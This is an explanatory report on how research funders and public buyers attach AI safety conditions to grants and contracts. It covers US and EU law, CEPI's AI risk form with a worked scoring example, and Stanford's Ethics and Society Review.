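# Safety conditions that research funders and public buyers attach to AI, and how to keep them proportionate

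## What a condition on money is, and what makes it proportionate

Public agencies and charities fund research on artificial intelligence (AI), and governments buy AI products for their offices, hospitals, schools and police forces. These funders and buyers can attach safety conditions to their money. A safety condition is a requirement about the building, testing, release or use of an AI model, and the recipient must meet it to get or keep a grant or contract. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, sets such conditions for AI tools that learn from biological data. The General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, has drafted an AI clause for its contracts.

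A condition on money binds only those who take the money, whereas a law binds everyone within its scope. An agency can write a condition without waiting for a legislature, and a developer with other sources of income can ignore it. Much of the argument over these conditions is about how burdensome they should be, and for whom. A reporting duty that takes a large company's compliance department an afternoon might take a university group a month. People usually call a condition "proportionate" when it imposes a suitable burden, but they mean at least two different things by the word.

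### Grants and public contracts

In the United States, a statute distinguishes contracts from grants. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), a federal agency must use a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services "for the direct benefit or use of the United States Government". It must use a grant when its principal purpose is to transfer something of value to a recipient who will carry out a public purpose authorised by Congress, and it doesn't expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be, it must use a cooperative agreement. The thing of value can be something other than money, such as computing time on a government machine. An agency would therefore use a grant to pay a university to study why language models make things up, and a contract to pay a firm for a chatbot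 that answers taxpayers' questions.

Public buyers and funders have different concerns. A public buyer is a government body that buys AI products or services. It uses them itself and answers to citizens for the results. A funder gives money or computing time for research and development but seldom uses what the project produces, so its concern is what others might do with the result after the project ends.

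Neither a research funder nor a public buyer needs a law that spells out each condition, because the recipient can say no. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the Supreme Court of the United States stated the general rule that a party objecting to a condition on federal funding can decline the funds. It cited a 2003 case about public libraries, which Congress had required to install filters if they wanted federal money for internet access. The Court had rejected the libraries' challenge because any library could still offer unfiltered access at its own expense. A public buyer that sets conditions is doing what any customer does when describing what it wants to buy.

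Payers often don't use this power. *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analysed more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, transparency 5.3%, cybersecurity 3.0%, and fairness and accountability 2.4%. Counting clauses is a rough measure, since one strict clause can matter more than ten vague ones, but such small shares suggest that most of these buyers bought AI much as they would buy any other software.

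### Where a condition can bite

A payer can impose a condition at five points: when it decides who may apply, reviews the proposal, writes the terms of the award, monitors the work, and responds to a breach.

Eligibility rules are the easiest conditions to administer. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to require every AI vendor to provide a fact sheet about its product before it can win or renew a contract. A clerk can check whether the sheet is there. The drawback of this simplicity is that every bidder must meet the same requirement, whether it sells a spelling checker or a tool for setting bail.

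Review before the award allows more judgement. In the *International Bio Funders Compact*, a public pledge that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) launched with CEPI, bioscience funders promise to review proposals for biosafety and biosecurity before they pay, and to assess afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice. The pledge covers bioscience in general, but the method is easy to apply to AI. For example, a reviewer of a plan to train a model on virus genomes might ask the applicants to leave out viruses that infect humans. NTI argues that funders have significant leverage at this stage. Nobody has built anything yet, so plans are easy to change. According to NTI, many funders still do no rigorous review of this sort.

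Funders can also set conditions in the terms of the award itself. A grant agreement might require a team to run misuse tests and send the funder the results before publishing the model. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that, in US federal grants, such terms rank below both the statute that created the programme and federal regulations. An agency can therefore use an award to add to the law's requirements, within limits, but not to contradict them.

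The timing of a condition matters, especially for public buyers in Europe. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), the main EU law on public purchasing, a buyer who changes a running contract may have to hold a new competition if the change adds a condition that would have let in other bidders or produced a different winner. One way to avoid this is to include a clear review clause in the original tender documents. Vendors replace AI models while contracts are running, and the Federation of American Scientists found that some US state contracts last a decade or more. A European buyer planning a contract that long would do well to write into the tender a duty to re-test each new model.

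Monitoring starts after the parties sign the agreement. A city that licenses a translation tool for its housing office could require the vendor to report monthly error rates for each language and let the city inspect a sample of the translations. A funder could ask for a yearly list of who has access to a tool. A cooperative agreement is the US form of grant best suited to monitoring, because the agency already expects to be involved in the work.

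Sanctions make the other four enforceable. The eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, part of the online text of US federal rules, sets out escalating steps for federal grants. An agency may start by adding specific conditions to the award. If it concludes that these cannot cure the breach, it can take stronger steps, such as temporarily withholding payments. FEMA's *Remedies for Noncompliance*, from the US disaster agency, lists the heavier ones: refusing to cover a cost, suspending or ending the award, withholding further awards for the project, and starting proceedings to debar the recipient. If a developer skipped the tests it had promised, the agency could hold back the next instalment until the results arrived. Sanctions weaken as the money is paid out, because after the last payment the payer must rely mostly on claims for repayment and the recipient's hope of future awards.

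The directive guarantees European buyers a right to terminate a contract in only three situations: when a change to the contract should have led to a new competition, when the contractor should have been excluded at the start, and when the EU's Court of Justice has found that the award involved a serious breach of EU law. Failing to test a model as promised is not one of these, so the right to terminate for it has to come from national law or the contract itself.

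An American agency can also end a grant when the recipient has done nothing wrong. Under the existing rules it may do so, where the law permits, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, the President's budget office, and 41 other agencies proposed to widen this ground to any termination "in the interest of" the agency, and to add a similar power to suspend awards. Congress has delayed the rule until 11 December through a stopgap spending law of 2 September, according to AAMC's *President Signs Continuing Resolution Extending FY26 Funding to December* (2026). *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), urges scientists to lobby for a longer delay. The proposal matters for safety conditions because a recipient who keeps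 every promise normally gains some security in return, and that security weakens as agencies become freer to end any award.

### Conditions on development and conditions on use

Some conditions govern how a developer makes and releases a model. They include testing for dangerous abilities, filtering harmful material out of training data, and limiting the release of the weights (the model's trained parameters). Other conditions govern how an organisation uses the model. They include having a person check its output, tracking its errors, and letting people appeal if they lose a benefit because of it.

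Funders tend to set conditions on how a model is developed, because it does not yet exist when they award the grant. Buyers are usually choosing among finished products and know the setting in which their staff will rely on them, so their contracts tend to set conditions on use. The overlap is still wide, since a buyer can ask for test results from before the sale, and a funder can require managed access, which limits the finished tool to users who meet set criteria.

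The choice between them decides who has to do the work. Only the developer can filter the training data, for example. A clause that makes the software vendor responsible for benefits appeals puts the duty on a party that cannot carry it out, because only the agency that runs the benefits office can give claimants a hearing. The two also differ in whether a failure can be corrected. If caseworkers stop checking a system's output, their managers can notice and start the checks again. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can download a copy and no later sanction can undo that, so a condition on release has to take effect before the release.

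### Two measures of proportion

A condition is proportionate when it matches both the risk of the project or use and the recipient's capacity. Risk covers how bad the harm could be, how likely it is and whether anyone could undo it. Capacity covers the staff, money and expertise that a recipient can devote to compliance. Risk and capacity need not rise together, so the riskiest work may sit with an organisation that is poorly equipped to manage it, as four invented cases illustrate.

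| | Little capacity | Ample capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Two graduate students train a model to sort photographs of beetles | A multinational sells a parks department software that transcribes meetings |
| **High risk** | A four-person team trains a model to design viral proteins | A large contractor sells a state a system that flags benefit claims as fraud |

Light terms clearly suit the students' beetle project, and heavy terms suit the contractor's fraud system. The multinational's ability to fill in long forms doesn't justify requiring them for its transcription software, though a payer may be tempted to. The protein team is the hard case because its tool may need the strictest testing of the four, and the team has nobody whose job is compliance. The team may have to give up the project if the funder sets terms by risk alone, but setting them by capacity alone would allow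 a dangerous tool to be released with almost no checks.

An organisation's capacity is a poor guide to risk, because risk depends on what a model can do and who can get hold of it, while capacity depends largely on the payroll. A small team can start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and so inherit abilities that another organisation paid to create. Contract size is a poor guide to risk for similar reasons. The Federation of American Scientists put the median value of a set of more than 600 state AI contracts from 2023 at about $1 million, a modest sum for a government, yet states use AI in criminal justice and health care.

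*Specific conditions* (2024), part of the US grant rules, lets an agency adjust an award's conditions based on the recipient's record and its ability to meet the expected goals. The purpose is to protect public money, so a weak recipient is more likely to be given extra conditions than to be excused from them. "Scaled to capacity" can therefore mean either less paperwork for a small team or closer supervision of it, and anyone who asks for proportionate conditions needs to say which they mean.

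### Legal limits

Under the American doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make a benefit conditional on something the constitution forbids it to command, even if nobody has a right to the benefit. A 2013 Supreme Court case applied this to a law that funded work against HIV/AIDS abroad. The groups that sued did not contest the law's ban on spending the money to promote prostitution, but they did contest a requirement that each organisation adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Six justices struck down that requirement. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for, which are generally lawful, from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The requirement controlled outside speech because an organisation could not profess one belief when spending the government's money and a different one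 in the rest of its work.

Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear". Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas in dissent, thought the line had little to do with free speech. He argued that nobody had coerced the groups, since they could refuse the grant, and that a grant for one activity frees funds for another.

An agency may require tests of the AI model that its grant pays for, but it may not require the laboratory to declare agreement with the government's views on AI risk. It is less clear whether an agency could bar a recipient from publishing the weights of any of its models, including those the grant did not pay for. Such a term would reach outside the funded programme, but the ruling protects speech, and the Court did not consider whether publishing weights is speech. In a second ruling in the same dispute, the Court held 5–3 that the foreign affiliates of American organisations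 have no First Amendment rights, so the government could impose the pledge on them (SCOTUSblog, *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, 2020). These limits do not apply to private charities that fund research, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

Article 70 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive lets buyers set special conditions on how a supplier performs a contract, including social and environmental ones, if the conditions are linked to the contract's subject-matter and announced in the tender documents. Article 18 requires buyers to treat firms equally and act transparently and proportionately. A hospital buying software to sort emergency patients could therefore require that a nurse be able to override it, but would struggle to justify requiring the vendor to test unrelated products for other customers. These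 rules do not usually apply to grants.

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the directive and two related ones. Bestek's *Inside the Leaked Act's Performance Rules* (2026), based on a draft leaked in July, finds that the successor to Article 70 would still leave performance conditions to the buyer and would name security and resilience among their permitted aims. Under the final proposal, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, buyers could no longer require a bidder's turnover to exceed half the contract's value, and could require earlier public-sector work only if the contract's complexity justified it. Both changes would help small firms qualify to bid. The proposal leaves the purchase of research and development services to a separate European Innovation Act. Jones Day, in *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement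 Act* (2026), expects no adoption before late 2027, and the Commission's timetable adds two years before the regulation applies, so the 2014 rules will probably govern European AI contracts until at least the end of 2029.

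## The case for funders requiring safeguards before an AI tool is built

Supporters of early conditions usually cite biological AI tools as their example. These are models trained on biological data to give predictions, insights or designs. A vaccine developer might use one to find a version of a viral protein that keeps its shape in storage. Zakaria (2026) writes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools can yield insights that once took years of laboratory work, but that someone could also repurpose them to develop new pathogens.

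The argument builds on NTI's point that funders have leverage at the start of a project. Two years into a grant, a team has trained its model, promised the code to collaborators and perhaps told a journal that it will share everything. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, write that research funders have largely tried to reduce risks only once the technology exists. CEPI, where both work, wants safeguards in the plan from the outset.

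For many of these tools, the funder may also be the only outsider with a say. Rules on advanced AI tend to target the largest general-purpose models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate biological risks from general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A university group can train a useful protein model with a tiny fraction of that, and a model that only designs proteins isn't general-purpose anyway.

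Open release strengthens the case for acting early, because once a team publishes a model's code and weights, users can remove its safeguards. Many biological tools are openly available, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Developers must choose longer-lasting safeguards early, such as leaving hazardous data out of the training set or offering the tool only through a website they control. But the Forum warns that frontier AI systems may weaken even these by helping users restore abilities that a developer filtered out, or approximate a restricted tool from public papers and software. If so, an early condition can delay misuse and make it harder, but can't rule it out.

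Many scientists accept the principle. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that more than 100 senior researchers from more than 20 countries signed commitments that grew out of a 2023 safety summit. GeekWire reports that the signatories call for safety and security reviews of new protein-design models before release. According to The Decoder, they generally favour open access but accept limits on tools with unresolved risks. These commitments are voluntary, but a funder can make them terms of a grant. Carter and Olsen say that CEPI wants to base its own practices on them.

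### CEPI's Biosecurity Policy

CEPI published its first Biosecurity Policy in February 2026. The policy covers biosafety (preventing accidents with dangerous organisms) and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse). Shallcross and Hebbeler, in *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, list nine requirements for recipients of CEPI funding. Recipients must obey applicable laws, assess the risks of their work, organise effective oversight, handle samples properly and plan for emergencies. They must also protect sensitive data, check whether their work could produce a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential, and buy synthetic DNA responsibly. The ninth requirement, which covers AI, is to develop and apply emerging technologies responsibly.

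Awardees report on all nine requirements in a compliance table from CEPI (2026). For each requirement, they give evidence and declare full or partial compliance, or explain that it doesn't apply, and a biosecurity manager signs the table. CEPI asks for a sample of completed risk assessments, but only a signature for DNA purchases. The evidence for the AI requirement is a separate risk form, which awardees must complete if they use or develop AI tools "to predict or modify viral sequences".

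An awardee who breaks the policy can ultimately lose the funding. CEPI is applying the policy to new awardees first while it works with existing partners, and it expected to add the policy to its code for third parties in mid-2026. Shallcross and Hebbeler say the aim is to clarify expectations, not to add administrative burden, although an applicant with an AI project still has to complete at least two forms.

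### How the AI form works

CEPI's *AI tool risk identification*, dated 2 February 2026, is a template that applicants fill in and CEPI staff review. It covers large language models, biological AI tools, software that joins the two, and agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. This scope is wider than the trigger in the compliance table, so a team building a chatbot to help run clinical trials could reasonably be unsure whether it has to fill in the form.

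Applicants begin by describing the tool, its developer and its intended use. They state whether the project includes laboratory work and whether that work is likely to produce a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential. Then they score the tool on four questions:

- **Added harm.** Could an expert use the tool to cause harm more efficiently, quickly or easily than with existing tools? The scale runs from 1 (no change in likelihood) to 4 (significant increase).
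- **Lowered barriers.** Could the tool enable a non-expert to cause harm, by accident or on purpose? The scale runs from 1 (neutral) to 4 (greatly lowers the barrier).
- **Autonomy.** How far does the tool work without human guidance? The scale runs from 1 (entirely non-autonomous) to 4 (highly autonomous).
- **Benefit against risk.** The scale runs from 1 (benefits greatly outweigh risks) to 5 (risks greatly outweigh benefits).

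Applicants justify each score and describe the relevant safeguards. Those who plan to make the tool fully open-source must justify that too.

Because CEPI measures added harm against existing tools, a model that only matched a hazardous tool already in circulation would score 1. That makes sense if CEPI wants to know how much its grant would add to the world's risk. But the baseline changes as new tools appear, so ten successive projects could each score 2 against the tools before them and together raise the risk a great deal.

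Applicants then fill in a table of safeguards. They state whether access will be open to anyone through fully open-source code, open to anyone through an interface, or restricted to certain users. They also state how they will filter the training data and what guardrails the interface will have, and list safety tests by their own team and by outsiders, along with other protections such as cybersecurity. CEPI also asks whether the proposal includes work and a budget for safety testing.

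Applicants then rate the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place. They score the same four subjects again, this time all from 1 to 5, and add a row for laboratory work, where "no" counts as 1 and "yes" as 5. The form also has a box for an overall rating, but CEPI gives no formula for it, no rule for converting the four-point answers to five points, and no score at which a project fails.

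CEPI's biosecurity team and its scientific or technical staff review the form. They can choose among five outcomes:

1. The information is insufficient, and the applicant must supply more.
2. CEPI rejects the tool, the activity or the proposed safeguards.
3. The project needs further evaluation by CEPI's governance bodies because of its risk.
4. CEPI agrees in principle, but requires extra oversight and tracking in the project's risk register before it provides funding.
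5. CEPI accepts the project as described.

CEPI may require outside experts to evaluate a tool, software or data if it sees a potential for "high or uncertain risk". It may also require managed access where it considers this necessary. It sets no numerical threshold for either requirement. The word "uncertain" gives its staff wide discretion, since nobody can be sure what a model will do before it is trained.

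CEPI plans to use managed access itself. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform still in early development, would support vaccine work from pathogen tracking to regulatory submissions. Users who want riskier capabilities would have to pass stricter checks. Carter and Olsen report that participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi stressed that decisions about which users to trust should depend on context and that representative bodies should oversee them. A check designed around well-known Western universities could shut out the laboratory closest to an outbreak.

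### A worked example

Suppose five university researchers ask CEPI to fund a model that designs vaccine antigens, the molecules a vaccine uses to train the immune system. Like a real laboratory described in Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025), they want to use computational design to make antigens more stable and increase their yield. The researchers will train the model on published protein structures and stability measurements. The model will suggest small changes to one viral surface protein, and they will make the best candidates as isolated proteins, without handling any virus. They want to publish the model's code and weights.

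For the descriptive part, this is a biological AI tool for immunogen design, and the next step is preclinical testing. The project includes laboratory work, but that work won't produce an enhanced virus because an isolated protein can't replicate. The group could reasonably score the four questions as follows.

| Question | Score | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Added harm | 2 of 4 | Experts already have free tools for stabilising proteins, but this one should do somewhat better on its target |
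| Lowered barriers | 2 of 4 | Users need some biology and programming, though AI agents can increasingly help with both |
| Autonomy | 1 of 4 | Researchers choose every input and decide which designs to make |
| Benefit against risk | 2 of 5 | More stable antigens would help vaccine makers, but nobody has yet shown that the model works |

A score of 2 for lowered barriers allows for a user who has an AI agent. The group might choose 1 because a beginner would struggle to run the software, but that is less safe to assume than it used to be. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent evaluations in which AI agents could already perform initial steps in choosing and operating several biological tools. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* says that coding agents have also matured in ways that make computational biology easier to enter.

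In the safeguards table, the group writes that it will train only on selected data and run its own safety tests before release. It has no budget for outside testing. It leaves the line for interface guardrails blank because people who download the model will run it on their own machines.

The group carries its four scores over to the residual-risk table because its safeguards do little to restrain someone who has a copy of the model. The laboratory work adds a score of 5. CEPI doesn't say how to combine the rows, but two obvious methods are taking the average and taking the highest score. The table below applies both to the group's plan and to two alternatives. In the first, the group gives only approved users access to the model, through its website, which arguably lowers the scores for added harm and lowered barriers to 1. In the second, the group publishes the model but does no laboratory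 work.

| Plan | Laboratory work | Added harm | Lowered barriers | Autonomy | Benefit against risk | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release, with laboratory work | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Approved users only, with laboratory work | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Open release, no laboratory work | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |

Neither method works well. Dropping the laboratory work, which involves only isolated proteins, cuts the average by 0.8. Restricting access cuts it by 0.4, although the release is the only step that nobody can reverse. If CEPI's staff took the highest score instead, restricting access would make no difference. They would have to consider the reasons for the scores as well, which may be why CEPI left the formula out.

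The fourth outcome, agreement in principle with extra oversight, seems the best fit. The scores are low, so rejection would be excessive. But the group plans an irreversible release and has only its own tests to show that the model is safe. CEPI could require an outside evaluation of the finished model and managed access until the results arrive. If the evaluators found nothing worrying, the group could publish the weights as planned. If the group had proposed restricted access and budgeted for an outside test from the start, CEPI might well have accepted the project as described.

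These terms are fairly demanding for five academics, because somebody has to run a server, check who is asking for access and work with the evaluators. CEPI says it may fund such measures where it considers them necessary.

The outcome could differ for a model that forecasts how a whole virus might evolve. Such a model would help vaccine makers prepare for new variants, but an honest applicant might score its added harm at 3, which would give CEPI good reason to send the proposal for further governance evaluation. BioPharma Boardroom's *Apriori Bio Secures $1.1 Million from CEPI to Enhance AI-Driven Vaccine Platform* describes a CEPI grant for related work on how influenza varies, with results and related data to be published open access. Publishing results is different from publishing a model, but CEPI has promised both wide access and careful control, and these can conflict in projects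 like this one.

### What other funders require

Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, sets general duties and has no scored form. Its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy* applies to all the research it funds, including AI work that could pose biological risks. Organisations must show that they have considered how to ensure the responsible use of technologies such as AI-enabled design tools. Researchers must point out risks in their applications, consider safer methods, assess the project's risks before they start, and report significant changes in risk during the project. Wellcome will take an organisation's capacity and local context into account, but the organisation must at least follow nine international agreements, standards and guides. Wellcome pays for biosafety and biosecurity training, and for staff to manage biological risks where an institution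 has none. Its *Grant conditions* page refers to action against grant-holders who break its terms.

The antigen group would have less to fill in for Wellcome than for CEPI. However, Wellcome requires every researcher it funds to seek independent expert advice on managing risk, while CEPI requires outside evaluation only in some cases. Wellcome lets researchers find their own adviser, for example on a local biosafety committee, but a committee with strong expertise in laboratory containment may know very little about machine learning.

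UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder of research, takes a similar approach. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* lists, among risky activities, giving unrestricted access to predictive and computational technologies that may enable such research. The antigen group's release plan might therefore count as a risk in its own right. UKRI can make an award depend on a review by a local safety committee. It can also add conditions to individual awards, including a right to follow up on how the researchers are managing the risk, according to its scale. UKRI announced in *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* that its grant application form would include a new question from early 2026 to help it respond in proportion to the risk.

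The International Bio Funders Compact, the pledge to review research before and after funding it, dates from June 2024. NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* names CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio as the first signatories, and NTI's page about the pledge lists the same three. Signatories also promise to draw up an implementation plan, put a person or team in charge of the reviews and share good practice.

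In the full text, NTI gives examples of how signatories could keep these promises. They could review computer-only proposals whose designs might cause harm if physically made. They could inspect laboratories, or write clauses that let them suspend or end funding after a major violation. They could also share records of research they declined to fund, which would make it harder for a rejected applicant to take the same plan to another funder unnoticed. None of these steps is compulsory, because each signatory writes its own plan. The pledge also has only three signatories, so applicants can still turn to many other funders.

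The Compact led to a framework for reviewing proposals, published in 2026 as NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks*. Funders apply it only to shortlisted proposals, after they have judged the science. They start with a rapid screen for pathogens of known epidemic or pandemic risk, changes that could make a biological agent more harmful, and agents whose potential for large-scale harm is unknown. A proposal with none of these skips the detailed assessment. NTI's *Risky Business* says this screen takes "minutes, not weeks", so it adds little delay for low-risk research.

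Proposals that the screen flags get a detailed assessment. Research with agents that could cause widespread harm to humans should go ahead only if the funder and the researchers can meet four requirements. The work must be safe, secure and responsible, and the researchers must have taken steps to minimise the residual risk. They must give adequate assurance of substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly. They must also show that no safer research could achieve the same goals. Finally, the funder and the researchers agree on measures to reduce the remaining risks, such as a plan to pause the work and notify the funder if the researchers discover something unexpectedly dangerous.

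This guidance would not help a funder assess the antigen model. NTI excludes AI-enabled biological design that could lead to physical products, such as engineered organisms or synthesised sequences, and says a separate framework is forthcoming. For now, it directs funders to other guidelines for research done entirely on computers. CEPI's form has gaps, but it does give reviewers questions about AI.

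Public funders could also attach safety terms to computing time. Governments provide it through the EuroHPC AI Factories in Europe, the AI Research Resource in the United Kingdom and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States. Teams need computing time before they can train a model, so the argument for acting early applies here too. UKRI applies its statement to all the activities it funds, whatever the funding mechanism, so it should cover a biological project that trains a model on computing time UKRI pays for. The project would have to manage misuse risk in general, but the statement does not require any particular test of the model.

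Public computing facilities could also help small teams restrict access to their models. The National Academies' *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), a set of slides from an April workshop, recommends that US government funders support managed-access platforms that host biological design tools. On such a platform, the antigen group could limit who uses its model without running its own server.

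### Relying on the applicant's word

A weakness of CEPI's form is that applicants describe and score their own tools while asking for money, which gives them a reason to choose low numbers. Honest applicants can also get the scores wrong, because experts in protein stability may know little about how someone might misuse a model. The antigen group, for example, could have written 1 for lowered barriers in good faith.

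CEPI's own staff make the decision. Both the biosecurity team and the scientific or technical staff review the form, and they can demand more information or bring in outside experts. The lead researcher signs a statement that the information is accurate and must tell CEPI as soon as reasonably possible if the assessed risk changes. These checks should catch an implausible score but are less likely to catch an omission, since the reviewers start from the applicant's own description. The process is also too new to have much of a track record, and CEPI's web page of biosecurity forms has listed the AI template as still "in development".

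UKRI tries to reduce the penalty for honesty by telling applicants that declaring a misuse risk "will not prejudice funding decisions", as long as they have suitable safeguards. CEPI makes no such promise in its template, and rejection is one of the template's five outcomes. A funder can't guarantee money for every project, but it could promise to treat a candid high risk score better than a low one that its reviewers later correct.

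Outside evaluation is the most convincing part of CEPI's answer because it doesn't depend on the applicant's judgement. But before the grant, experts can evaluate only a plan, because the model hasn't been trained yet. A funder that relies on outside evaluation therefore needs to require it in the grant agreement and schedule it before the model's release, while part of the grant is still unpaid.

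## The case for requiring researchers to think through harms instead

CEPI can ask every applicant the same four questions because its projects share one main danger, the misuse of biology. The projects in a general AI programme have no main danger in common. One round of grants might pay for a tutoring system, a model that reads satellite images and a sensor that detects stress in office workers. The tutoring system might learn to neglect the pupils most likely to drop out. A repressive state might use the satellite model for surveillance, and employers might use the stress sensor against their staff. A single list of safeguards for all three would be either too vague to help or full of measures that two of the teams don't need.

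Some funders therefore ask applicants to think through possible harms, without prescribing particular safeguards. Applicants say what could go wrong, whom it would hurt and what they will change in the design, and the funder can withhold the money until the account is good enough. Supporters argue that researchers should do this work because they know their data and methods best and can still change them. Supporters also argue that harm depends on where people use a tool. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes a proposed tool for diagnosing cancer that insurers might misuse to refuse coverage, a risk that testing the tool's accuracy would not have revealed.

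### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford has had such a condition since 2020, called the Ethics and Society Review. American universities have institutional review boards, but their purpose is to protect human subjects. Under federal rules, the boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what a project discovers, so a team that trains a model on existing data may face no ethics review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that most AI research at Stanford did not go through the boards, but that researchers often sought funding. The review's founders therefore persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the new review.

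Applicants file a statement with the proposal, usually about a page long. In the first part they describe risks to the society they are studying, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second they state a principle that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and describe the design decisions that put it into practice. A team worried that a health algorithm will be biased against Black patients might say that all such algorithms need an audit, then describe the data it will collect to audit its own. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a problem and argue that it was unlikely.

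HAI judges the science first, then sends a faculty panel only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a field close to the project and one from a different field. The panel has drawn on nine departments, including computer science, anthropology, medicine and philosophy. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the scores. The panel then discusses the proposals that worry it most and decides which teams must respond to the comments. The other teams also receive comments, but the panel recommends their grants straight away.

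If a team has to respond, the readers consider its written response, and the panel's chairs either accept it or ask for more. This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The panel can recommend against a grant as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

The tutoring system was a real proposal from six faculty members in computer science, education and psychology. The panel asked whether schools would use it to replace teachers, whose data would train it, and how the team would stop it from concentrating on pupils who were easy to retain. The researchers committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups of pupils, and working with experts in educational equity. HAI could hardly have put the commitment about teachers on a standard list for all its grants.

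### The first-year evaluation

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It required a response from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

The founders then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and researchers from 23 projects replied. Of those who replied, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and society review* (2021), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for that figure. All the respondents were willing to submit future projects to the review, with an interval of 87% to 100%.

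The second result is weaker than it sounds, because "willing" included people who would do it only if a funder required them to. They made up 37% of the respondents whose projects had passed without a response. All the respondents who had gone through the extra rounds said they would do so again voluntarily. That finding is more impressive, but it comes from a handful of people.

Interviews with 16 researchers clarify what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team that had planned to study well-being in buildings was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their work later. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's points about data collection might have mattered, but the team had already collected its data.

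Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes before the review, and there was no comparison group. Some applicants had chosen the programme because it included an ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive. A third of the projects did not reply. The confidence intervals account only for chance in a small sample, not for these problems. The founders were also evaluating their own scheme, although they brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. The survey could show only whether researchers thought their designs had changed, not whether the finished tools did less harm.

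The panel's written comments are firmer evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists from other departments who read the proposal raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. This supports the review but weakens one argument for it, that researchers are best placed to identify harms because they know their methods best.

Researchers disagreed about how much power such a panel should have. Eleven of the 16 interviewees thought it should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though five of those wanted it to exhaust discussion first. Some engineers feared that reviewers would start to trade scientific merit against social good, or would block research on the questions that most need study. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a rejected team can seek money elsewhere. They acknowledge that most funders might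 adopt the same review, which would weaken this reply.

### What Stanford changed

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US funder of basic research. Social Science Space's *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics* (2024) explains that a 2022 law requires the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals, and that the agency had asked for advice on how to do so.

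The main change at Stanford was more guidance for applicants. Several first-year researchers had found the original prompt vague, and one compared it to starting from a blank page. After more than 70 proposals, the organisers issued new instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, with a table of common risks and an example of how to reduce each one. One example is keeping all the data on the user's own device to reduce the risk that employers or governments use a sensing algorithm for surveillance. By 2024 the template took applicants through each risk in turn, with prompts about whose interests the project leaves out and what happens if the tool malfunctions.

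Stanford started with an open question and ended up with a list because applicants wanted one. But the list only covers risks to consider, and applicants still choose their own safeguards. The instructions could make statements more alike, since examples are easy to copy, and one person interviewed in the first year had worried about statements becoming "template-y".

One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and the examples in the prompt led its members to see that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel, which began to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.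 The review worked as intended, except that nobody could say which safeguard was sufficient. A funder that could prescribe tested safeguards would have helped the team more than another round of questions.

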